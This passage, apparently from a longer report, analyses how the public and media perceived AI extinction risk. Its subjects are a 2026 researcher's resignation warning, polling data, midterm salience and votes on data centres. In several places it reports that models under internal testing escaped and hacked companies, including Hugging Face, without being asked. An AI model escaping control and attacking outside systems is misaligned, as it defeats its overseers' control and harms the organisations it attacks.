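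Neri and Cozman concluded that experts who took a public position, rather than actual disasters, had so far changed how people perceived the risk. In December 2014, for example, Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end mankind. Hawking had scientific authority as a physicist, though he had not built AI himself. Neri and Cozman counted new companies and research institutes among the knock-on effects.

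AI had caused no disaster comparable in scale to extinction, so disasters had little chance to shape people's view of the risk as experts did. When faulty trading software at Knight Capital disrupted American share prices in 2012, few people would have called it an AI accident. The study is therefore good evidence that experts can create an association without a disaster, but it doesn't show whether experts or a disaster would have more influence if both were present. Counting posts also shows when people started discussing an idea, but not who persuaded whom. Neri and Cozman noted that tracing the idea's spread would take a separate analysis of the network of users.

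### News and comments in South Korea

Kim and Jung studied the period after ChatGPT became popular. They collected 56,468 articles mentioning generative AI that 115 South Korean outlets published on Naver, the country's largest web portal, between January 2023 and June 2024. They also took the ten most liked comments on each article, 68,393 in all. Software then sorted the text into topics by meaning.

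Neither journalists nor readers wrote mainly about danger. The biggest topics in the articles included business uses, robots, chip makers and the stock market. The biggest topic in the comments was short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall.

To find the risks in all this, Kim and Jung took a list of 22 from earlier research and measured how closely each topic matched the definition of each risk. They turned both into lists of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. They considered scores below 0.5 too low to mean much. These were the highest:

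| Rank | News articles | Readers' comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cybersecurity (0.576) | Misuse (0.507) |
| 2 | Misuse (0.558) | Industry disruption (0.506) |
| 3 | Industry disruption (0.518) | Governance (0.492) |
| 4 | Governance (0.510) | Labour market (0.483) |
| 5 | Made-up answers (0.508) | Leaks of confidential information (0.482) |

Kim and Jung concluded that the press amplified some risks, especially cybersecurity, but that readers did not share much of this emphasis and amplified misuse and job losses instead. This fits the British research on risk reporting described earlier, in which people combined the news with their own experience.

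The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. Job losses scored below Kim and Jung's own threshold in the comments, and most of the gaps between risks ranked next to each other are tiny. A high score also shows only that a text is about a subject, so an article advertising security software would match "cybersecurity" as well as one warning of an attack. Kim and Jung acknowledge that they had no fully objective measure of amplification.

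The study is even less informative about catastrophe, because extinction was not among the 22 risks. The closest was "governance", whose definition includes problems with human control over AI. One commenter wrote that ChatGPT was a human-made disaster that brought to mind *The Terminator*, with machines overpowering people and keeping them as servants, but the software classified this comment under cryptocurrency losses.

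### Killer robots

The Korean commenter easily pictured an AI catastrophe. Films have shown killer robots for decades, so loss of control over AI may not lack imagery.

Public attention to AI risk has come in waves, even though those pictures have been around since *The Terminator* came out in 1984. Attention rose after late 2014 and again in 2023, when more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. By March 2026 it had faded so much that the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described a society that had moved on to using AI to plan children's birthday parties. Six months later, attention returned. Film imagery might make people more receptive to a warning, but something else has to explain why attention rises and falls when it does.

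Journalists also used pictures of robots less than one might expect. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warning that AI could kill everyone. Eight stories about it from 9 and 10 September, in outlets including Axios, Fortune and Semafor, give a rough idea of the pictures editors chose. Two had Anthropic's logo and two had photographs of well-known figures in AI. Others had a screenshot of posts, a still from CBS News and an explosion shaped like an AI symbol. Only *Inside the growing fear that AI could wipe out humanity* (Shulman, 2026) had a picture of robots, a stock image of robot hands.

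Coverage referred to the films more often in words than in images. The Information named one in its headline, *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*. Coxon told Fox News that the technology was "basically out of science fiction", and a sceptical Daily Wire article quoted the interview.

There is little evidence on whether such pictures raise concern. Kim and Jung cite a study by Schwarz of 501 of the most-viewed YouTube videos about AI. It found that people were more likely to watch and comment on videos that emphasised a threat to society. But people can watch a frightening video for fun, and a video can present AI as a threat without showing a robot.

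Pictures of robots could plausibly make other scenarios easier to dismiss too, because someone who thinks loss of control means armed robots may see none and stop worrying. But not all the sceptics of September 2026 argued that way. On his blog Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that complete extinction was too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he took AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks seriously. He complained that people use "existential risk" to mean very different things, a problem that a better picture would not solve. Accumulative risk, by contrast, has no equivalent of *The Terminator*, and a public that already has one picture of AI catastrophe may not look for a second.

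### The events of September 2026

The warning came after models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing internally escaped and hacked companies in July, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported. One target was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By September, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow AI development. OpenAI's leaders issued their own warnings a few days before Coxon resigned.

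On Tuesday 8 September, Coxon, who was 27, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...".

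Coxon's argument was narrower than that line suggests. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. Coxon said researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his personal estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10 percent. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". He later clarified that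 he considered today's models low risk, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. He worried about future AI that became far more capable by repeatedly improving itself. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

By Wednesday 9 September the story was on national radio and international news wires. Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI had told reporters that it had started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). On Wednesday, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at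 OpenAI, joined the company's board and safety committee. He said he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without better alignment.

The OECD listed the resignation in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards (*Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks*, 2026), although the event involved no action by an AI system. The resignation had what the rating studies call signal value.

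Politicians of both American parties reacted within about two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. The Democratic speechwriter Jon Favreau and the Trump-supporting investor Bill Ackman both responded with the word "concerning" (Gilmour, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Researcher's Apocalyptic Warning That AI May 'Kill Us All' Sends Chills*).

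The warning gave some politicians an occasion to promote proposals they already supported, so the speed of their response does not mean that the warning changed their minds. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, called Coxon's thread "exhibit number 739" in the case for an AI "kill switch" bill. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a briefing for senators the following week.

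The message lost details as it spread, as messages did in the chain experiments. Coxon had written about the end of the decade, around 2030, whereas Hubinger's estimate ran to about 2036. VandeHei and Allen opened by saying that all three researchers were warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". The Information summarized a safety researcher as warning that his company believed AI could kill all humans within a decade, but Hubinger had offered that time frame as his own view. Other details survived, as when VandeHei and Allen told readers that nobody was calling AI an imminent threat and Stanciuc stressed that the figure was a personal estimate.

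### How much attention the warning drew

Coxon's posts passed 100 million views on X overnight. The Associated Press described this as 100 million people, but one person can view a post several times. Ground News, a site that collects coverage from many outlets, counted 448 articles on its page *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Says AI Labs 'Gambling With Our Lives'*, though some were probably copies of the same wire reports.

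Mrinank Sharma had resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". His post got about 1 million views and 5,000 reposts in two days, or one repost for every 200 views. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) copied the first of Coxon's posts when it had 70 million views and 87,500 reposts, or one for every 800 views, about a quarter of Sharma's rate. A lower rate is somewhat expected, because a post that travels widely reaches many people with little interest in its subject. But the gap still counts against the idea that Coxon's words were simply more moving. His post may owe more of its reach to who shared it and how X's software promoted it.

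The speed of the decline is harder to measure, because totals of views and articles only go up. Search volume can fall, but it is hard to interpret without more context. For example, Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June 2025 and stayed high until they dropped back on 2 August, and no event clearly explains both dates.

The lead topics of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* give a rough indication of how long Coxon's warning held attention. The 29 September edition, three weeks after the resignation, led with talks between the United States and China on AI. The next two led with an agreement between AI companies and the White House, and with cyberattacks. The newsletter's readers follow AI safety closely, so the public may have moved on sooner. New events also kept AI in the news, so it is hard to say how long the warning would have held attention by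 itself.

### Why this warning spread

Earlier warnings had made similar claims but reached far fewer people, which allows a crude comparison. The views and most of the dates below come from Lichtenberg.

| Warning | Views on X | Did someone resign? | Had models escaped and hacked companies? | Had opinion turned against data centres? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, May 2023 | Not given | Yes | No | No |
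| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Yes | No | No |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million | Yes | No | It was turning |
| AI company employees sign a letter, July 2026 | Not given | No | Yes | Yes |
| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 100 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**Personal sacrifice.** A warning should be more believable when the person giving it loses something by it. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic, one of the world's most valuable companies. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* recounts that he told Axios he had left before his shares vested (became his to keep), so he would not profit if his warning raised the company's value. Leike and Sharma had also given up jobs, but Nolan observed that Coxon's warning stood out because senior colleagues still at Anthropic agreed with it publicly. Their agreement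 came weeks before the company hoped to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

"Above 10 percent" is easy to repeat, but such figures were not new. Hinton had put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similar from loss of control. The number may have mattered more because of how journalists used it. In *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Axios thus added an image that Hubinger's post lacked, using a passenger plane rather than a robot.

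**Earlier incidents.** The July escapes fit the timing well, since Sharma's warning came before them and Coxon's came after. They also provided real examples to support the later warning. Marks cited models that had hacked into real companies without being asked to. But the incidents were not enough on their own. The employees' letter also followed the first escapes and had many more signatories, yet it did not cause a comparable political reaction.

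**Distrust of AI companies.** Lichtenberg thinks the main difference was an audience that already resented the industry, after months of rising opposition to data centres. But distrust can also weaken a warning that comes from the companies themselves. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up AI, critics hear hypocrisy or marketing. Many people dismissed Hubinger's reply as a sales pitch. Someone who has just quit is easier to believe, because they have inside knowledge and no longer have anything to sell for the company.

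Organised help is another possible explanation for the attention Coxon received. On 24 September the media company Pirate Wires, citing unnamed sources, reported that a public relations firm had been booking his interviews, although he had said he was not working with any outside organisation. Smith (2026) covered the report on the conservative site RedState in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*. If the report is right, Coxon's supporters were acting as what Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs. Such help would account for the television interviews better than for the overnight surge on X, which came before most of them.

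Luck may also have mattered. Lichtenberg suggests that arbitrary details, such as the hour of a post or which large account shares it first, can set off a cascade. True and false claims can both spread this way, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence about the danger.

One episode is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Between February and September the escapes happened, opposition to data centres grew and the models became more capable, and then Coxon's colleagues spoke up. We also notice this warning because it spread, and there may have been others with the same features that nobody remembers.

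Coxon's warning is still a problem for the strongest version of the imagery explanation, in which people ignore dangers they can't picture. His posts named no victim or place and described no scene of disaster. But they had a protagonist, a young man who had left a famous company, and television could interview him. A vivid messenger may have partly made up for a danger that was hard to show.

However, he suggested little that his audience could do. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the warning left people anxious and unsure what to do next. The midterm elections came eight weeks later, and AI drove hardly any votes in Buchanan's poll.

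## Opinion polls: wide concern about AI, low priority

Pollsters asked Americans about AI in the weeks after Coxon's warning and again around the election on 3 November. Their figures for how much AI mattered to voters range from one percent to more than half. These figures could all be right, because the pollsters asked people to do different things.

### How worried Americans say they are

Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026), about two and a half weeks after Coxon resigned. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, quotes the question: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In total, 73 percent were concerned, with 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Another 14 percent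 were not so concerned, and 11 percent were not concerned at all.

The phrase "could potentially" covers even very unlikely outcomes. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000 can reasonably be somewhat concerned about it, so the poll doesn't show that most Americans think extinction is likely. The share who were very concerned, 38 percent, is a safer estimate of how many people take the danger seriously.

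The question also doesn't separate loss of control from deliberate misuse. A respondent who imagines terrorists using AI to design a virus can truthfully answer "very concerned". When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The 73 percent therefore includes many people who mainly fear humans misusing AI.

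CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. That is compatible with Quinnipiac's 33 percent, because Quinnipiac made respondents choose between worries that people can hold at the same time.

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly, and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly the same share wanted the government to protect workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

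That near tie is some evidence against the imagery explanation, because job losses are much easier to picture than losing control of AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could "just see a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on the interstate. Few people could describe losing control of AI in such detail, yet about as many wanted the government to prevent that as to prevent job losses.

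People also seem more worried for humanity than for their own jobs. In a Gallup poll reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete. The comparison with Quinnipiac's 73 percent is rough, because Gallup asked only workers, and about technology in general. But if concern depended on a concrete and personal threat, we would expect more people to worry about their jobs than about humanity.

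### Whether the warnings changed opinion

High concern after Coxon's warning doesn't show that the warning caused it. To find out, we need a question pollsters asked in the same words before and after the warning.

Quinnipiac has polled people on whether AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55 percent expected more harm and 34 percent more good, as Roser reports. In September the figures were 53 and 34 percent.

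The two polls had 1,397 and 1,202 respondents. With simple random samples of that size, the margin of error on the change is about four points, so the true change probably lay between a fall of six points and a rise of two. Pollsters weight their samples to match the population, which widens the range a little. The July escapes and Coxon's posts therefore can't have raised this number by much. People could have become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to make their daily lives worse, and the question would not have measured that.

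Opinion had turned against AI well before September. In November 2021, Pew Research Center asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one. When Pew asked again in June 2026, 52 percent were more concerned and 9 percent more excited, a ratio of nearly six to one. The 2021 introduction to the question defined "artificial intelligence computer programs", and Pew later changed it, but Pew treats the results as one trend. The June survey ended before the escapes and Coxon's resignation, so they could not have contributed to the change.

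The share of workers in Gallup's poll who feared that technology would make their jobs obsolete also rose, by seven points in a year. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that Americans had become more concerned about AI's environmental effects over the same period.

A gradual rise across several worries looks more like the result of years of news and personal experience than of one frightening message. This fits the amplification framework, in which a long run of dull reports can raise alarm. Events in September may have changed how often people thought about AI, but these questions don't measure that.

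### Liberals and conservatives

The rise in concern about extinction was almost entirely on one side. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares the shares who were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity:

| Group | 2023 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

Neither group comes close to Quinnipiac's 73 percent. YouGov asked about the end of humanity, while Quinnipiac asked about a potential threat to survival. The firms also recruit people differently. Quinnipiac calls random phone numbers, and YouGov surveys a panel that people sign up to join. Roser left polls of sign-up panels out of his comparison because they can be badly biased. But a constant bias would largely cancel out between YouGov's earlier and later results, so the 19-point rise among liberals is more trustworthy than the percentage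 at either end.

Surveys with random samples show the same pattern. In Pew's June survey, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76 percent of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54 percent of Republicans.

Party cues are one possible reason. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and Republicans may have followed him while Democrats reacted against him. Another possibility is that people fear a powerful technology more when the other party is in government. That would explain why liberals became more worried between 2023, when Joe Biden was president, and 2026. But conservatives should then have become less worried, and they didn't. Perhaps a general rise in concern offset the drop, but two readings three years apart aren't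 enough to tell.

Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. They differed more over environmental harm and competition with other countries, which are both easier to picture than loss of control.

### Why the figures for priority differ

Pollsters also asked voters about their priorities. EconoTimes reports results from AP-NORC, which surveyed 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October, and from Gallup, which surveyed registered voters from 1 to 19 October. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit poll results. The table also includes the one percent figure from Buchanan's firm, Cygnal.

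| Poll | What people told the pollster | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CBS News exit polls | Whether data centres were a factor in their vote | A major factor for over half |
| AP-NORC | Which issues were among the most important to their vote | 35% for AI |
| Gallup | How important an issue was to their vote | 30% "extremely important" for data-centre construction |
| Cygnal | What drove their vote | 1% for AI |

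The biggest difference is how much the issues competed. In AP-NORC's poll, 85 percent named the economy, 84 percent the cost of living, 69 percent healthcare, 64 percent the war with Iran and 35 percent AI. Those shares total 337 percent, so respondents named more than three of these five issues on average and could name AI without leaving out the economy. If only one issue can drive each person's vote, the shares can't total more than 100 percent, and anyone who chooses AI can't also choose prices.

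The same opinions can produce very different poll results depending on how many issues voters may name. In a hypothetical group of 100 voters, AI is the top issue for one, ranks second to fifth for 14, sixth to eighth for 20, and lower for the other 65. AI gets 1 percent if a pollster asks for their top issue, 15 percent if the pollster asks for their top five, and 35 percent if they may name as many as they like and each names eight.

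Poll results also depend on how much importance respondents have to claim. The war with Iran was among the most important issues for 64 percent of people in AP-NORC's poll, but "extremely important" to 47 percent in Gallup's, about three quarters as many. Reducing AP-NORC's 35 percent for AI by the same proportion would give about 26 percent in Gallup's format. Gallup's figure for data-centre construction was 30 percent. Most of the difference between 35 and 30 may therefore come from the wording, and voters may have given data centres slightly more weight than AI in general. The estimate is too rough to be sure, since one poll covered all adults and the other only registered voters.

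CBS News got the highest figure by asking specifically about data centres, and "a major factor" is easier to agree to than "extremely important". Its respondents had also just voted, and some lived in places with a data-centre measure on the ballot. CBS News noted that data centres were not the most important issue.

Cygnal's figure is the least well documented of the four. Buchanan gave it in a webinar, so it deserves less weight than a figure published with its question and sample. But it would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion, since even ten percent would leave AI far behind the cost of living.

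### How the economy holds up

Question wording can't explain all of AI's low ranking, because the economy loses much less support than AI when voters must pick a few issues instead of rating each one. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig 2026) reports that 84 percent of registered voters told Pew the economy was very important to their vote, almost the same as AP-NORC's 85 percent. When Navigator had midterm voters pick only five issues, 60 percent included the cost of living and 39 percent included jobs and the economy.

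For *As the 2026 midterms approach economy is front and center* (2026), Pew Research Center asked registered voters in July to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted congressional candidates in their district to talk about. Twenty-nine percent gave an economic answer, including 15 percent who mentioned the cost of living or affordability.

Many people count AI among the issues that matter, but hardly any put it first. When people could name several issues, 85 percent named the economy and 35 percent named AI. When they could name only one, those shares fell to 29 percent and one percent, so the economy kept about a third of its support and AI about a thirty-fifth. The polls differ in date and sample, and wanting to hear about an issue is not the same as voting on it, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

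AI was also missing from the top of Navigator's list. Xu and colleagues reported six leading issues: the cost of living, jobs and the economy, healthcare, Social Security and Medicare, corruption, and immigration, which was last at 30 percent.

Another answer in Cygnal's poll shows that people can care about AI without voting on it. Mills reported that when the firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. AI did well here, but respondents were comparing it only with other industries, not with priorities such as prices or wages.

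Congressional staff expected AI to be a low priority for voters. In the spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staff which three issues they thought would matter most to voters in November. Ninety-three percent included the cost of living and 6 percent included AI or data centres, with hardly any difference between the parties. A staffer who believes this can read that three quarters of the public fears for human survival and still see no electoral reason to act. The survey came before the July escapes, but the November results largely matched the staffers' expectations.

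### Agreement, weak opinions and missing costs

Some poll respondents agree with whatever statement they are given, out of politeness or inattention. In an opt-in online poll that Roser describes, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, 3 percent agreed.

Easy agreement probably adds something to the highest figures about AI, such as the 91 percent in Quinnipiac's poll who thought it important to establish guardrails, but it can't account for most of the concern. People in AP-NORC's September poll rated some goals for AI policy as more important than others. About eight in ten gave high importance to human control, but only about half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China. Some other questions asked people to choose between "more harm than good" and "more good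 than harm" rather than agree with a statement, and more people chose harm.

Weakly held opinions are a bigger problem. Someone who has never thought about AI and extinction will usually answer a question about it anyway, and might answer differently a month later. Political scientists call these answers non-attitudes. A middle option lets such people answer without taking a side, and 37 percent of Pew's respondents chose it in June, saying they were equally concerned and excited.

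When Ipsos asked 2,545 American adults from 9 to 13 October whether AI was good or bad for society, 17 percent called it "extremely bad" and 2 percent "extremely good". Strong opponents of AI far outnumber strong supporters, but about four in five Americans are in neither group. Someone who vaguely dislikes AI can easily tell a pollster they are "somewhat concerned" without it affecting their vote.

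Quinnipiac's survey may have created some of the concern it measured. Respondents answered a series of questions about AI, its dangers and the people who run AI companies, which made the subject easy to bring to mind. Open-ended questions avoid this problem, so they measure public salience better, though their results are harder to classify.

Most questions about AI policy also leave out the policy's trade-offs. Quinnipiac's poll included one, and 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". When the pollster offered four options for the pace of development, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

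Slower development is a drawback, but most respondents would not expect it to harm them personally, and those who already think AI is moving too fast would see it as a benefit. A harder test would be to ask respondents whether they would still support the standards if their pension fund lost money or a new cancer drug arrived two years later. Support might hold up, but in the polls so far, people have been able to ask for safety without giving up anything they want.

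### When voters see no difference between the parties

The one percent may understate how much people care, because an issue can decide a vote only if the candidates differ on it, and many voters see little difference on AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither to do a good job. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. That survey had 3,554 respondents (Butler, 2026, *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms*).

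In the account of voting behind Wlezien's model, an issue pushes a voter towards the closer candidate by the issue's weight multiplied by the difference between the two candidates' distances from the voter. Suppose Ruth, the Ohio bus driver, is 3 points from one candidate on the cost of living and 7 points from the other. Her weight for the issue is 0.55, so it pushes her towards the first candidate by 0.55 × (7 − 3) = 2.2.

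Neither candidate has promised anything close to what she wants on AI, so both are 9 points away and the push is 0.02 × (9 − 9) = 0. If her weight for AI rose to 0.30, the push would still be zero, and she would still tell Buchanan's interviewer that AI had not driven her vote. If one candidate moved to 1 point away from her, the push at her original weight would be 0.02 × (9 − 1) = 0.16, too small to matter much. At a weight of 0.30, it would be 2.4, more than prices contributed before.

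AI can decide votes only if voters give it more weight and parties offer different policies on it. We can't tell from the one percent figure which condition is missing, so we need measures that don't depend on the candidates.

In December 2025, AP-NORC asked people to list, in their own words, up to five issues that the government should work on in the coming year. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) reports answers covering a wide range of economic and domestic problems. Sixteen percent of people mentioned education or student debt and 12 percent mentioned crime or violence, but AI was not listed among the leading answers. People could name five issues, including ones on which the parties differed little, so AI's absence from the leading answers suggests that they gave it low priority, at least before the events of 2026.

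In the CBS News exit polls, most Republicans did not want a data centre near them, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, although many of them were Democrats already. Voters may have given the issue little weight compared with party loyalty, or Republican voters may have thought their own candidates were sceptical of data centres too.

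Voters may not give an issue more weight just because politicians talk about it more. A quarter of midterm voters in Navigator's poll thought Republicans were focusing on transgender issues, but only 13 percent called those issues an important reason for their vote. Candidates in 45 states mentioned AI on their websites, but this could likewise have little effect on voters.

### What would count as salience

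A poll would be good evidence of public salience if people had to give AI a place that something else wanted. At least four results would qualify:

- More people name AI when a pollster asks an open question about the country's problems.
- AI keeps most of its support when people may choose only one or two issues, as the economy does.
- Some voters reject a candidate from their own party because of the candidate's position on AI.
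- The first three results last for months after the last big story about AI.

The third would be the most important politically. If one percent of voters switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would move by two points, enough to decide a close race. But the one percent in Cygnal's poll may include people who would have voted the same way without AI. To find out, a pollster would have to ask them whom they would otherwise have chosen, and a typical sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten of them.

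AP-NORC's open-ended question about the government's priorities is easier to repeat. AP-NORC asked it in December 2023, 2024 and 2025, so a December 2026 survey could use the same method about three months after Coxon's warning. If many more people named AI than a year before, the September warnings would have led people to name AI as a priority unprompted, as well as to express worry when asked about it.

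## Political cases: which AI harms led to votes and laws

Very few voters chose candidates because of AI in the November 2026 elections, but voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local contests held the same day. Over the previous 18 months, American governments had also adopted rules on sexual deepfakes, children's use of chatbots and catastrophic risk. Only some of these harms involve a picture or a victim, so comparing them is one way to check how much imagery affects political salience.

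### How problems reach lawmakers

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that pushes an issue onto the political agenda. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea in *After Disaster* (1997), added that such events are uncommon, that their harm falls on a particular place or community, and that the public and policymakers learn of them at about the same time. Officials and lobbyists therefore have no chance to agree beforehand on how to describe the problem.

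Birkland found that disasters change the agenda most when organised groups are ready to use them. Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on an oil spill law, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska. Environmental groups already had demands when the spill happened. Hurricanes did far more damage, but no comparable movement campaigned for better hurricane policy.

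The escapes of OpenAI and Anthropic models in July 2026 fit only part of this definition. They were sudden and suggested that worse could follow, but they harmed a few companies rather than a town, and Coxon's resignation harmed nobody.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why even an ideal focusing event may not lead to a law. Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that recognised problems, workable proposals and favourable politics develop largely separately, and that a law becomes likely when someone brings them together during a brief opportunity, or "policy window". A vivid picture can make people recognise a problem, but passing a law also requires a workable proposal and a majority.

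Laws can also pass without much public attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in four countries. When voters paid little attention, politicians deferred to people with expertise, mainly company managers, who usually got what they wanted. When voters paid attention, politicians had to consider their views, and the managers' expertise counted for less. On this theory, governments could regulate an obscure AI risk without public demand, but probably in a form the industry would accept.

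These theories suggest five questions to ask about each AI harm. Was there an image or a victim? Did it leave people directly worse off? Did they have somewhere to act? Was one side organised? And what was the result?

### Data centres

Mills reported that voters approved a restriction on data centres or a statement of opposition to them in 27 of the 41 contests. In another 13, they rejected a proposal that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review for industrial projects, including data centres. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 21 measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 20,000 homes, and five others banned them outright. Some votes, including one in New Jersey,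 were only advisory.

Such contests tend to happen where a project or petition has already caused a dispute, so the 41 places are not a representative sample of the country. National polls are a better guide, and three asked about building data centres nearby: Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) and Politico's *Poll* (2026).

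| Poll | Where the data centre would be | Date in 2026 | Opposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup | In your area | March | 71% |
| Annenberg | In your area | February–March | 49% |
| Annenberg | In your area | June–July | 61% |
| Politico | Within three miles of your home | January | 28% |
| Politico | Within three miles of your home | October | 50% |

The levels of opposition differ partly because the polls worded their questions differently. Gallup asked specifically about data centres for AI, and a quarter of Annenberg's summer respondents neither supported nor opposed new ones. The trend is clearer, since opposition rose steeply in both polls that repeated the question. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports a similar change in a Pew survey of 10,548 adults. The share who thought data centres were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby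 rose from 30 to 49 percent between January and August.

Power bills contribute to this opposition, but probably less than politicians often suggest in campaign speeches. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 Americans that the Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere designed in November 2025. People who thought a data centre would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. When Ansolabehere also accounted for the effects people expected on pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life, the estimated effect of prices fell by about half. Expected quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor.

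That last result is less informative than it looks, because "quality of life" can cover almost any objection. Someone who dislikes data centres because of their owners may also say that a data centre would make the town a worse place to live.

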